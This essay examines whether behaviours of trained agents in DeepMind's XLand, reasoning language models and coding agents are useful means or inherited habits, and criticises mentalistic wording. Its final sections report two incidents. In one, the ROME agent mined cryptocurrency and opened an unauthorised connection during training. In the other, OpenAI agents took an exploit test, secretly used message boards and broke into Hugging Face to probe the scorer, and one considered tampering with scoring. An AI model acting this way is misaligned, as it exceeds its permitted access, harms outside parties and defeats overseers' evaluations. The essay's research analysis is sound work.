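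Adding another kind of training task could show whether the habit of picking up useless objects depends on having to carry objects often. The library has a rule that replaces an object with a different one as soon as the agent holds it. A task could require the agent to make a red circle by picking up a blue pyramid, then put the circle down and stand next to it. The agent would have to pick up the pyramid but would hardly have to carry anything. If agents trained on such tasks also picked up useless objects in the test, the habit would not require frequent carrying.

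## Do words such as experimentation and tool use overstate what was seen

DeepMind's best-known evidence about XLand consists of a few episodes that the team described with words such as "experimentation", "tool use" and "understands". Each of these words already partly explains the behaviour. Experimenting means acting to learn from the result, and using a tool means moving one thing to affect another, so a reader who accepts the words has partly accepted that the behaviours are means to an end. By contrast, an experimenter can count how often an agent picks up a useless object without deciding what the agent was trying to do.

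Stooke and colleagues present three episodes in detail. In the first, an agent holding a black pyramid is looking for a way to an orange floor when it sees a yellow sphere and takes the pyramid there instead, which its goal also allows. In the second, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but no ramp leads up to it. The agent throws objects around until a slab lands partly on the upper floor, then freezes the slab with its gadget and walks up. In the third, set in a big open room with three cubes, the yellow and black cubes must each be near the purple one but not near each other. The agent rearranges the cubes for most of a minute until they meet these conditions.

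The paper reports no success rate for any of these episodes and no comparison agent in the same situation. DeepMind's blog post adds three clips of agents reaching the purple pyramid in different ways, also without a count of failures.

| What happened | The team's word | Plainest description that fits | Evidence that would justify more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moved three cubes about until the goal was true | "Experimentation" | It rearranged the cubes repeatedly, then stopped | Each new arrangement depends on how the last one failed |
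| A thrown slab landed against a ledge, and the agent froze it and climbed | "Tool use" | It threw things, froze one and walked up it | Agents do this often, and freeze ramp-like slabs more than others |
| The agent's estimate of future reward jumped when it saw the pyramid beyond the slab | "Understands" | The estimate rose | No such jump when the pyramid is visible but out of reach |
| The agent had not yet solved the cube puzzle | "Confused" | Its moves had no clear order | An internal signal that distinguishes having no method from having far to walk |
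| The network's activity looked like its activity at the end of another successful episode | "Content" | The two patterns were similar | Producing the pattern artificially makes an agent stop |
| The agent did not lead a player that was following it to the right floor | Lacks "theory-of-mind" | It never scored on this task | Failures across many tasks that depend on what the other player wants |

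Stooke and colleagues are often careful. They only "hypothesise" that the agent is confused, and they suggest that its play with the cubes could be a general fallback for when it can't solve a task directly. In its post, DeepMind refers to "glimpses of tool use" and admits that intentions are difficult to pinpoint. But the wording gets less cautious as the account gets shorter. In the case study, the agent "stumbles upon" the right arrangement of cubes. In the paper's introduction, agents experiment "through directed exploration", and the abstract lists "trial-and-error experimentation" and "simple tool use" as findings.

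### Three cubes and a random control

Stooke and colleagues call the cube puzzle a very hard exploration problem because only a tiny share of the possible physical states satisfies the goal. It is that hard while the cubes are scattered around a large room, but the agent began by bringing them together, which made the rest of the puzzle much easier.

Suppose an agent drops the black and yellow cubes at random points within the distance that counts as near the purple one. If the same distance counts as near for every pair, the chance that the black and yellow cubes are not near each other is

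$$\frac{3\sqrt3}{4\pi}\approx 0.41.$$

Random dropping would therefore solve the puzzle in about two attempts out of five, and within five attempts 93 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, since real cubes can't overlap and XLand may measure nearness differently. But the agent in the episode took several attempts, so it did no better than expected of an agent that learned nothing from its failures.

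An agent that does learn from its mistakes would respond differently to different ones. If black and yellow are too close, it should move one of them to the far side of the purple cube. If yellow is too far from purple, it should bring yellow back and leave black alone. With a few hundred episodes, a researcher could check whether agents make the appropriate correction more often than chance. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in Alchemy and found that an agent that seemed to be investigating its potions played much like one that dipped stones at random.

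The episode can't show that the agent picks out the relevant objects either. The team had removed most other objects from the part of the room the agent could reach, and the goal mentioned all three remaining cubes.

The agent stopped once the cubes were in the right place, even though it couldn't see its reward. This is the best evidence in the episode for a word like "recognises". Yet the team judged from the agent's internal state and its estimate of future reward that it was "still clearly not content" at that moment. So either the agent stopped for some reason other than recognising success, or these internal readings are a poor guide to what it recognises.

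### Did the agents learn to build ramps?

XLand's generator never produced a floor that players couldn't reach, so no training task required an agent to make its own ramp. If agents build ramps when they need them, they have found a useful means that training never specifically rewarded. This would be better evidence for the useful-means view than anything the agents did with cubes.

In July 2021, within days of DeepMind's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies how soon advanced AI might arrive, posted a question on the forum LessWrong titled *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*. He found the ramp-building the most impressive of DeepMind's results but suspected that the team might have picked out lucky episodes. The videos show agents reaching higher floors several times. But according to the paper's list of hand-written tasks, the agents never earned any reward on Tool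 Use Climb 1, in which they must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. Kokotajlo wondered whether this was a typo, because a chart in DeepMind's post appears to show some reward for a "tool use" task.

Another reader pointed Kokotajlo to the paper's discussion of failed tasks. Stooke and colleagues write that agents build a ramp in some tasks but fail in tasks that require several ramps to climb several floors. The reader guessed that agents can sometimes build one ramp but never more, and Kokotajlo accepted this.

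The guess may be right, but it doesn't quite fit the list, which describes Tool Use Climb 1 as having "a higher floor" (singular) and includes no other climbing task. The task may have needed more ramps than its description suggests, the filmed task may not be on the list, or the list may contain an error. The chart could also refer to Tool Use Gap 1, where the target lies across a gap in the floor, since the agents did score on that task.

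Even if the agents can build a ramp, nobody outside the team can tell how often they do. If throwing things around produced a usable ramp in one episode out of 100, a team that ran 1,000 episodes would have about ten successes to choose its clips from. The list of tasks wouldn't show the success rate, because it only records whether the agents ever reached a rewarding state.

Stooke and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the agent throws objects. It may be looking for a ramp underneath them, or it may have a general habit of increasing the disorder around it when it doesn't know what to do. More episodes could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent is looking for a ramp, it should move objects large enough to cover one and leave an object alone once it has looked underneath. If it is only increasing disorder, it should throw whatever is nearest, including things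 it has already thrown.

Researchers who study animals have also had to define tool use. Benjamin Beck's *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980) counts an object as a tool only if the user is responsible for positioning it properly. By that standard, a slab that happens to land at the right angle isn't a tool, but it might become one if the agent freezes it because of where it landed. If agents freeze slabs on the floor just as often as slabs propped against a ledge, the agent combined three familiar actions (throwing, freezing and walking up slopes) by luck.

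### What the team could read from the network

DeepMind's post also makes claims about what goes on inside the agents. It describes them as "aware of the basics of their bodies and the passage of time" and as clearly recognising when they are in a rewarding state.

These claims rely on a map of the network's internal activity. Stooke and colleagues sampled 180,000 moments from episodes on test tasks and recorded the activity of three parts of the network at each one. For each part they fitted a Kohonen network of 900 cells, arranged in a plane so that similar states fall into the same cell or neighbouring ones. They then calculated the share of states in each cell that had a given property, such as the agent holding an object. If the share is high in some cells and low in others, a researcher can guess from the cell alone whether the property holds.

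The team counted a property as present in a part of the network if such guesses reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8, where

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right].$$

$TP$ is the number of moments with the property that the guess gets right, and $FN$ is the number it gets wrong. $TN$ and $FP$ are the same counts for moments without the property. Random guessing scores 0.5.

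A score of 0.8 can leave a good deal of error. Suppose the goal is true in 100 of 1,000 moments, and guesses are right 80 per cent of the time both when it is true and when it is false. They would correctly pick out 80 moments and wrongly pick out 180, so only 31 per cent of the picks would be correct. If the goal were true half of the time, 80 per cent would be correct. The 0.8 threshold is a minimum, so the actual figures may be better.

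The finding about bodies is modest. The team tested for whether the agent was holding something, and the agent receives exactly this information at every step. The map shows that the network still carries the information after processing it. "The passage of time" means that one can tell whether the episode is in roughly its first half, which isn't surprising in a network whose memory resets at the start of each episode.

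The result for rewarding states is more interesting because the agent can't see its reward, and the team tested this on worlds and games not used in training. This supports the word "detects", and perhaps "recognises" in the sense that a camera recognises faces.

But training had helped the network represent success. Its built-in predictor was trained on the correct answers, and whether the goal is true follows from the predicates by simple logic. A second estimate of future reward, also learned in training, did receive the reward from the previous step, and a further training term pulled the agent's own estimate towards it. It is therefore unsurprising that success could be read from the finished network. Testing whether agents learn to recognise success from open-ended play alone would require training them without the predictor and drawing the map again.

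The map also doesn't show whether the agent uses the information. Researchers could test this by overwriting the predictor's output. If the agent stops with the cubes in the wrong place when the output is changed to success, and keeps moving correctly placed cubes when it is changed to failure, then the prediction controls when the agent stops. Bastankhah and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they changed their agent's vectors.

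Some of the mental words on the map have exact definitions but mean much less than they do in ordinary use. An agent is "optimistic" when its estimate of future reward exceeds 7.5 on a normalised scale. It "knows it's rewarded" when its goal is true and the predictor is right about the predicates that make it true. It "knows the entire state" when the predictor is right about every predicate in the goal, including those in options it isn't pursuing.

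The last definition, "knows the entire state", leads to a doubtful conclusion. The team couldn't find this property in any of the three parts, and infers that agents attend mainly to the option they are following. However, the property depends on whether the network's own predictions are correct, and a network could predict every predicate fairly well without having any information about which predictions are wrong. A direct test would look for each predicate of the neglected options separately.

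In the ramp episode, the word "understands" is based on a jump in the agent's estimate of future reward. In training, an agent that could see its target could always reach it, so the estimate might jump when the agent sees the pyramid, whether or not the slab makes a usable ramp. The hand-written task Find Cube With Teaser could test this, because the agent can see its target cube but can't go straight to it. If the estimate jumps there too, it is responding to the sight of the target. The agents never scored on that task, which makes this explanation a little more plausible. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents give another reason for caution, since their reward estimates peaked at a wall.

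### Why critics distrust such words

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained about this kind of naming in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He argued that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics, and suggested naming the loop G0034 instead and then trying to convince somebody that it does part of what understanding does.

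The same exercise works on XLand's map. Suppose G0034 is true when the goal is true and a classifier gets the relevant predicates right. Few people would naturally call this "knowledge", although a philosopher who thinks that knowledge is reliably produced true belief might argue for it. With the neutral name, anyone who wants to call it knowledge has to argue for that word.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt extended the complaint to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They object to technical terms, such as "curiosity", that suggest a colloquial meaning without any argument that it applies. They also ask researchers to separate explanation from speculation. Stooke and colleagues mostly do this in their case studies, where they mark speculation with "could be" and "hypothesise", but not in their abstract.

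In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies McDermott's point to the names of tests. If researchers name a test after an ability, people tend to take a good score as proof of the ability. DeepMind's team named one of its tasks Solve AGI, after artificial general intelligence. The agent has to put a black sphere on a certain floor while another player tries to stop it. The agents scored on this task, but the name is clearly a joke, and no one will take the score as proof of general intelligence.

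Two other tasks, however, are named Object Permanence, a term from developmental psychology for a child's understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The agent sees a yellow cube on one side and a black cube on the other, then has to take a path from which it can see neither. The agents scored on both tasks, but a single success was enough to put a task on the paper's list. An agent that chose its path at random would reach the right cube in half of its episodes.

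Students of animal behaviour have argued about this for longer. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, "it rearranged the cubes and stopped" is clearly preferable to "it experimented". He added in a later edition that the higher explanation is allowed when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty. For XLand, that evidence would have to come from experiments like those in the last column of the table.

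Ape-language research shows what can go wrong without such evidence. The chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned some sign language, once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new compound word. Herbert Terrace and colleagues replied in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) that she may have named the water and then the bird. We would need to know how often Washoe paired signs that didn't make a good name to choose between these readings, just as we need a count of the episodes in which no ramp appeared to interpret the ramp clips.

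Summerfield and co-authors argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, is repeating some of the same errors. One of their four criticisms is that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems, and they say some studies in the field are good. They also warn that researchers worried about AI may over-interpret what they see. A company presenting its own agents also has reason to prefer the more impressive interpretation, though for a different motive.

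The criticism applies to XLand's three case studies, because the team made no prediction beforehand that the episodes could have contradicted. Another XLand experiment started from the hypothesis that agents would learn to avoid conflict as training went on. The agent could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other player's goal was to have the yellow one on a grey floor. Stooke and colleagues paired versions of the final agent from 13 stages of training with one another and ran 1,000 episodes for each pairing. Versions from later in training more often took the purple sphere, leaving the yellow one for the other player.

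This is much better evidence than a single film, but the colours had the same roles throughout, so an agent that had merely developed a preference for purple would have produced the same result. Langosco and colleagues' agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, which shows that such preferences can arise without any reason in the training tasks. Swapping the two colours in half of the episodes would have been an easy way to check for such a preference.

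### What the plain descriptions leave out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would defend some of the team's vocabulary. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires if this lets us predict its behaviour well. Most people treat a chess computer this way when they play against it. XLand's agents are good candidates by this standard, because an observer who knows an agent's goal can often predict which object it will approach, and could hardly do so from the network's weights.

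The stance predicts the agent's behavior less well at the chasm. An observer who credits the agent with seeing that the pit has no way out would expect it to stay at the edge, but it falls in. The team's suggestion that agents "assume that they cannot get trapped" fits the stance to the fall by adding a false belief, but the only evidence for that belief is the fall itself. The lack of such pits in training also explains the fall, and anyone who knew that training lacked them could have predicted it.

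The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", the refusal, before looking at the evidence, to accept that animals share traits with humans. He argues that the case for likeness is strongest in apes, because closely related species that act alike probably do so for similar reasons. XLand's agents have no common ancestor with us, so similar behaviour is much weaker evidence of similar causes, but his warning against deciding the question in advance still applies.

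The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a problem for Morgan's canon that doesn't depend on ancestry. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), he argues that sceptics often compare animals with an exaggerated picture of human thought, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. A person given XLand's cube puzzle might also push the cubes around for a minute without any theory of where they should go, and we would probably still say that she was experimenting. We should therefore watch people do the same task before deciding that the word doesn't apply to the agent.

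The claim that the agents lack a "theory-of-mind" shows that denying them an ability also requires evidence. It rests on a task in which the other player follows the agent everywhere, and the agent's goal is to get that player onto a certain floor. The agents never scored. The team then trained them on the easier version of the task for 100 million more steps, which took about 30 minutes, and they scored consistently. The paper describes the new skill as coaxing the other player to the floor, but the agents may have learned only to walk there themselves. If so, they failed earlier because they lacked practice in a situation where their own walking moves another player, and the failure had little to do with understanding other minds.

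The plain descriptions can also be too thin. "It moved the cubes several times" is also true of an agent that never stops, so it leaves out the most interesting fact about this one, that it stops. The team's description of the task Stop Rolling uses no mental words but still shows exactly what improved between generations. The agent earns reward while a sphere is neither in its grip nor on the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent lifts the sphere and drops it over and over, collecting reward while it falls. The fifth-generation agent throws the sphere up the slope and often traps it between its body and a wall.

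### Means, heuristics and habits

The term "convergent means", used in the wider dispute, has the same problem. It is harmless if it only refers to a step that helps towards most goals. One can check whether lifting a cube is such a step by going through a list of goals, without looking at any agent. But "means" also suggests that somebody takes the step because it helps. An observer who calls agents' cube-lifting a convergent means can easily go from saying that lifting is useful to saying that its usefulness explains why the agents do it.

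"Heuristic" is ambiguous in a similar way. In psychology, it usually refers to a shortcut that solves a problem well enough with little effort. Throwing objects around may not be a shortcut to anything. Even the team's most cautious reading, that the agent is "trying to increase the entropy of the environment", implies that the agent has an aim. One could avoid implying an aim by saying that the agent throws things more often after a while without reward, if that turns out to be true.

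The rival view's terms, "habit" and "leftover", are also loaded. They suggest that the behaviour serves no purpose, which needs evidence just as much. Psychologists test for habit by checking whether an action continues after its result has lost its value. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. When the rats next had access to the lever, with no pellets coming, they pressed it less, so their pressing had depended on how much they wanted the food. A year later, Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing.

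The closest comparison in XLand is a test in which the goal changed partway through an episode. The change barely lowered the agents' scores, so they can't have gone on pursuing the old goal for long. This is evidence against calling all of their behaviour habit. However, each of these goals had only one predicate, and the team recorded scores, so an agent could have picked up a few useless cubes on the way without anyone noticing.

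## The same dispute over language-model agents

XLand's agents began by acting at random, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with many habits. It has already learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and at this stage it is called a base model. Developers often then train it to imitate worked examples, and afterwards reward it on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems or software repairs. The text, examples and checkable tasks together correspond to XLand's task generator.

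Training on human text complicates both explanations. People write "let me check that" because checking is a useful means for them. A model trained on their text can learn to write the same words without ever having gained anything by checking, so the behaviour is at first only a statistical pattern for the model.

### Two models and a number puzzle

The best controlled study of where such behaviours come from is *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, by Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025). They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

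The team looked for four behaviours in the models' output: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). For example, a player using backward chaining to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and look for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers (30 − 25 + 3). All four behaviours help with many problems, so they are good candidates for convergent means.

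Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues think this explains the gap, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts. The models made four attempts at each puzzle, so a model that backtracks in 1 per cent of its attempts will backtrack at least once on about 4 per cent of puzzles, while one that backtracks in 20 per cent of its attempts will do so on about 59 per cent. XLand's filter had a similar effect, because it let agents practise only what they could already do a little.

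The team then changed Llama's behaviour before reinforcement learning began. They trained some versions to imitate solutions that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display chosen behaviours. They trained others on extra maths text that was either rich or poor in the four behaviours.

| Model | Preparation before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | About 60% |
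| Llama | None | About 30% |
| Llama | Examples showing all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| Llama | Examples showing all four behaviours, all with wrong answers | The same as with right answers |
| Llama | Examples with no reasoning, or with filler of the same length | About 30 to 35% |
| Llama | Maths text rich in the behaviours | About as good as Qwen |
| Llama | Maths text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

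The examples with wrong answers are the most informative. None of them reached its target, so Llama can't have learned the behaviours from examples of them succeeding. It copied them because they were in its training data, as the rival view would predict. The extra maths text supports the same explanation, because the two sets had the same size and format but differed in how often the behaviours occurred.

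The effects of reinforcement learning fit the useful-means view better. When Llama started with all four behaviours, this training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, although it rewarded none of them directly. Training data can explain how Llama acquired backtracking, but the best explanation for its increase is that it helped to solve puzzles.

However, usefulness for the puzzle wasn't all that determined which behaviours lasted. Llama kept using backward chaining or subgoal setting when it had learned only that one alongside backtracking. The game and the reward hadn't changed, so the behaviour's survival depended on what else the model could do. Qwen also stopped using behaviours it already had after imitating examples with no reasoning. Reinforcement learning didn't bring them back, though it should have if usefulness were enough to produce a behaviour.

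This evidence comes from two small models playing one game, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the behaviours that training strengthens to depend heavily on the task. They also used another language model to identify the behaviours from the models' wording. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of written checks would therefore fall even if Qwen was still checking as much as before.

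### Was the "aha moment" new?

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first training it on worked examples. The company reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that words such as "wait" often mark this behaviour, and that the reward depended only on the accuracy and format of the answers. Reconsidering therefore looks like a good case of a useful means that the model learned without being asked to.

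In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before that training, and found that it already produced a fair number of self-reflections, including "Aha", "wait" and proposals to verify the problem. So reinforcement learning didn't create the behaviour, which supports the view that it came from the text.

Self-reflection became more frequent after reinforcement learning. On the useful-means view, this happened because self-reflection helped the model, but Liu and colleagues found that answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a model may reflect most on the problems that are hardest for it, which could hide a real benefit.

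They also found a cause that has nothing to do with text or usefulness. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage $A$, which is positive for answers that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. It then divides by the answer's length $|o|$ in tokens (words or pieces of words), so each token is strengthened or weakened in proportion to

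$$\frac{A}{|o|}.$$

If two wrong answers have the same advantage, each token in a 2,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 200-token answer does. Training therefore tends to make wrong answers longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this division by length and a related division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. Some of the growth in length that developers had often taken as a sign of growing self-reflection may therefore have come from the algorithm.

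Other work also traces the behaviour to the base model. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compares a small Qwen model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The original already reflected on its answers, though much less often. *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026) follows the word "wait" from pretraining through later training, and compares reinforcement learning on base models that already use the word and on ones that don't. It also points out that a recent report of self-verification emerging in a very large model omits how often the base model used such markers, so a reader can't tell whether training created the behaviour or only made it more common.

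### The model that mined cryptocurrency

Self-reflection has an obvious possible use in solving a problem, but it is harder to see the use of some actions that ROME, an open-source coding agent, took during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers matched the alerts to episodes in which the model was running code. They found that it had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine.

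The developers say that no prompt asked for these actions and no task required them. They call the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret because a side effect, unlike an instrumental step, doesn't serve a goal.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the model's motive. One thought the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task. Another objected that the report gives no such motive, and suggested the model might have got distracted during a long task and made up an unrelated goal. The reply was that a model seeking money for an invented goal would still be seeking it as a means. That is true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because an observer can invent a suitable goal for almost any action.

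According to the report, the model earned reward only if its work passed all of a task's tests. Mined currency doesn't help code pass a test. The developers kept about 2,000 of roughly 60,000 candidate tasks, choosing ones of moderate difficulty based on how often their own model and several others could solve them. Before this training, the model had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text recording how stronger models worked in simulated environments. The developers had also collected examples of command-line work from programmers' forums, including system administration, where remote connections are routine. The unauthorised connection could therefore be a copied habit, though nothing in the report shows that it was.

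The reward itself may have strengthened useless actions. ROME's training divides an episode into chunks, most of which end when the model uses a tool, and gives each chunk the weight

$$G_k=\gamma^{\Delta}R.$$

$R$ is the reward at the end of the episode, $\Delta$ is the number of chunks still to come and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a successful episode, every chunk has a positive weight, whether or not it contributed to the success. The effect on useless actions should even out over many episodes, because the model also succeeds without them. But a rare action could become more likely after a few lucky episodes, before the effect evens out.

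The developers' account of the incident doesn't quote the model's reasoning, give the number of episodes involved or state whether those episodes earned reward. It does report that the alerts recurred across several runs with no clear pattern over time. If reward had steadily strengthened the behaviour, one would expect the alerts to become more frequent as training went on. The account is therefore weak evidence that reward taught the model to mine, and even weaker evidence that the model mined to complete its tasks.

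### OpenAI's agents and the scorer

A second incident, in July 2026, is much better documented. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote in their reasoning.

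The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent with an impossible task gets no reward for working honestly, so almost any alternative with some chance of success looks worth trying, as in the button example when the safe button gives no reward.

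Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the required data without solving their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject data obtained this way. METR concludes that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This is convincing, since they already had the answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. The break-in was therefore useless to them, and it seemed useful only because they were wrong about the scorer.

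Some agents also changed course when a step no longer seemed useful. One considered a way of tampering with the scoring, but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20 per cent. Another, which had coordinated much of the agents' work, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest in the break-in when other agents found no connection. This resembles the behaviour of the rats that pressed a lever less once they no longer wanted the food. However, the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have just run out of time.

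Other behaviour is harder to explain as an agent's attempt to raise its own score. Some agents ran experiments for other agents to learn from, even though these risked failing their own task or could only produce results after their own run had ended. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that training rewarded helping, the agents may have helped out of habit even when helping didn't raise their own score.

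Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the incident, according to an OpenAI presentation that METR cites. Training could therefore have strengthened the habit, but METR's report doesn't show whether agents that used the boards earned more reward. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the main model involved.

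The evidence about motives also has weaknesses. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions. METR also had to leave much of the reading to another OpenAI model, which often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. METR warns that its account of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable. A model that tends to accept an agent's account of itself will also tend to find motives, much as Summerfield and co-authors warn that researchers worried about AI may do.

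### Telling a means from a habit

The word "instrumental" can describe why an agent acts now or how it came to act that way. An experimenter can study why it acts now by changing whether an action is useful and watching what the agent does, as in the experiments with surplus keys. Studying how the agent came to act that way requires records of training.

| | ROME | The main OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
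| What training rewarded | Passing all of a task's tests | Not covered by METR's investigation |
| Training tasks | About 2,000, of moderate difficulty | Some training in collaboration, according to one researcher |
| Evidence of the model's reasoning | None in the account of the incident | About 1,200 records, seen by investigators |
| Chance to test the model now | Released, after the developers prepared safety training | None, since OpenAI has shut off access |

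Researchers could give ROME tasks where money would help, such as ones that require a paid service, and similar tasks where money would be useless. If it mined cryptocurrency only in the first kind, that would be good evidence that it mined as a means to complete the task. But the developers responded to the incident by preparing examples of safe behaviour for later training, so the released model might not mine at all, whatever caused the original mining.

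No one can run new tests on the OpenAI model, but the existing records allow a similar comparison. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. If agents with solvable tasks were just as likely to join the message board and help others, that would point to a habit. An impossible task evidently wasn't enough to make an agent join. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000 and 30 per cent of them had impossible tasks, that would be about 6,000 agents, five times as many as took part in the board, though many of them may never have found it.

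Neither comparison would show how the behaviour began. METR has called for independent investigators to examine that question after such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. For the message boards, the most useful records would be those from May onwards, which could show whether agents that used a board earned more reward than agents that worked on the same tasks without one.
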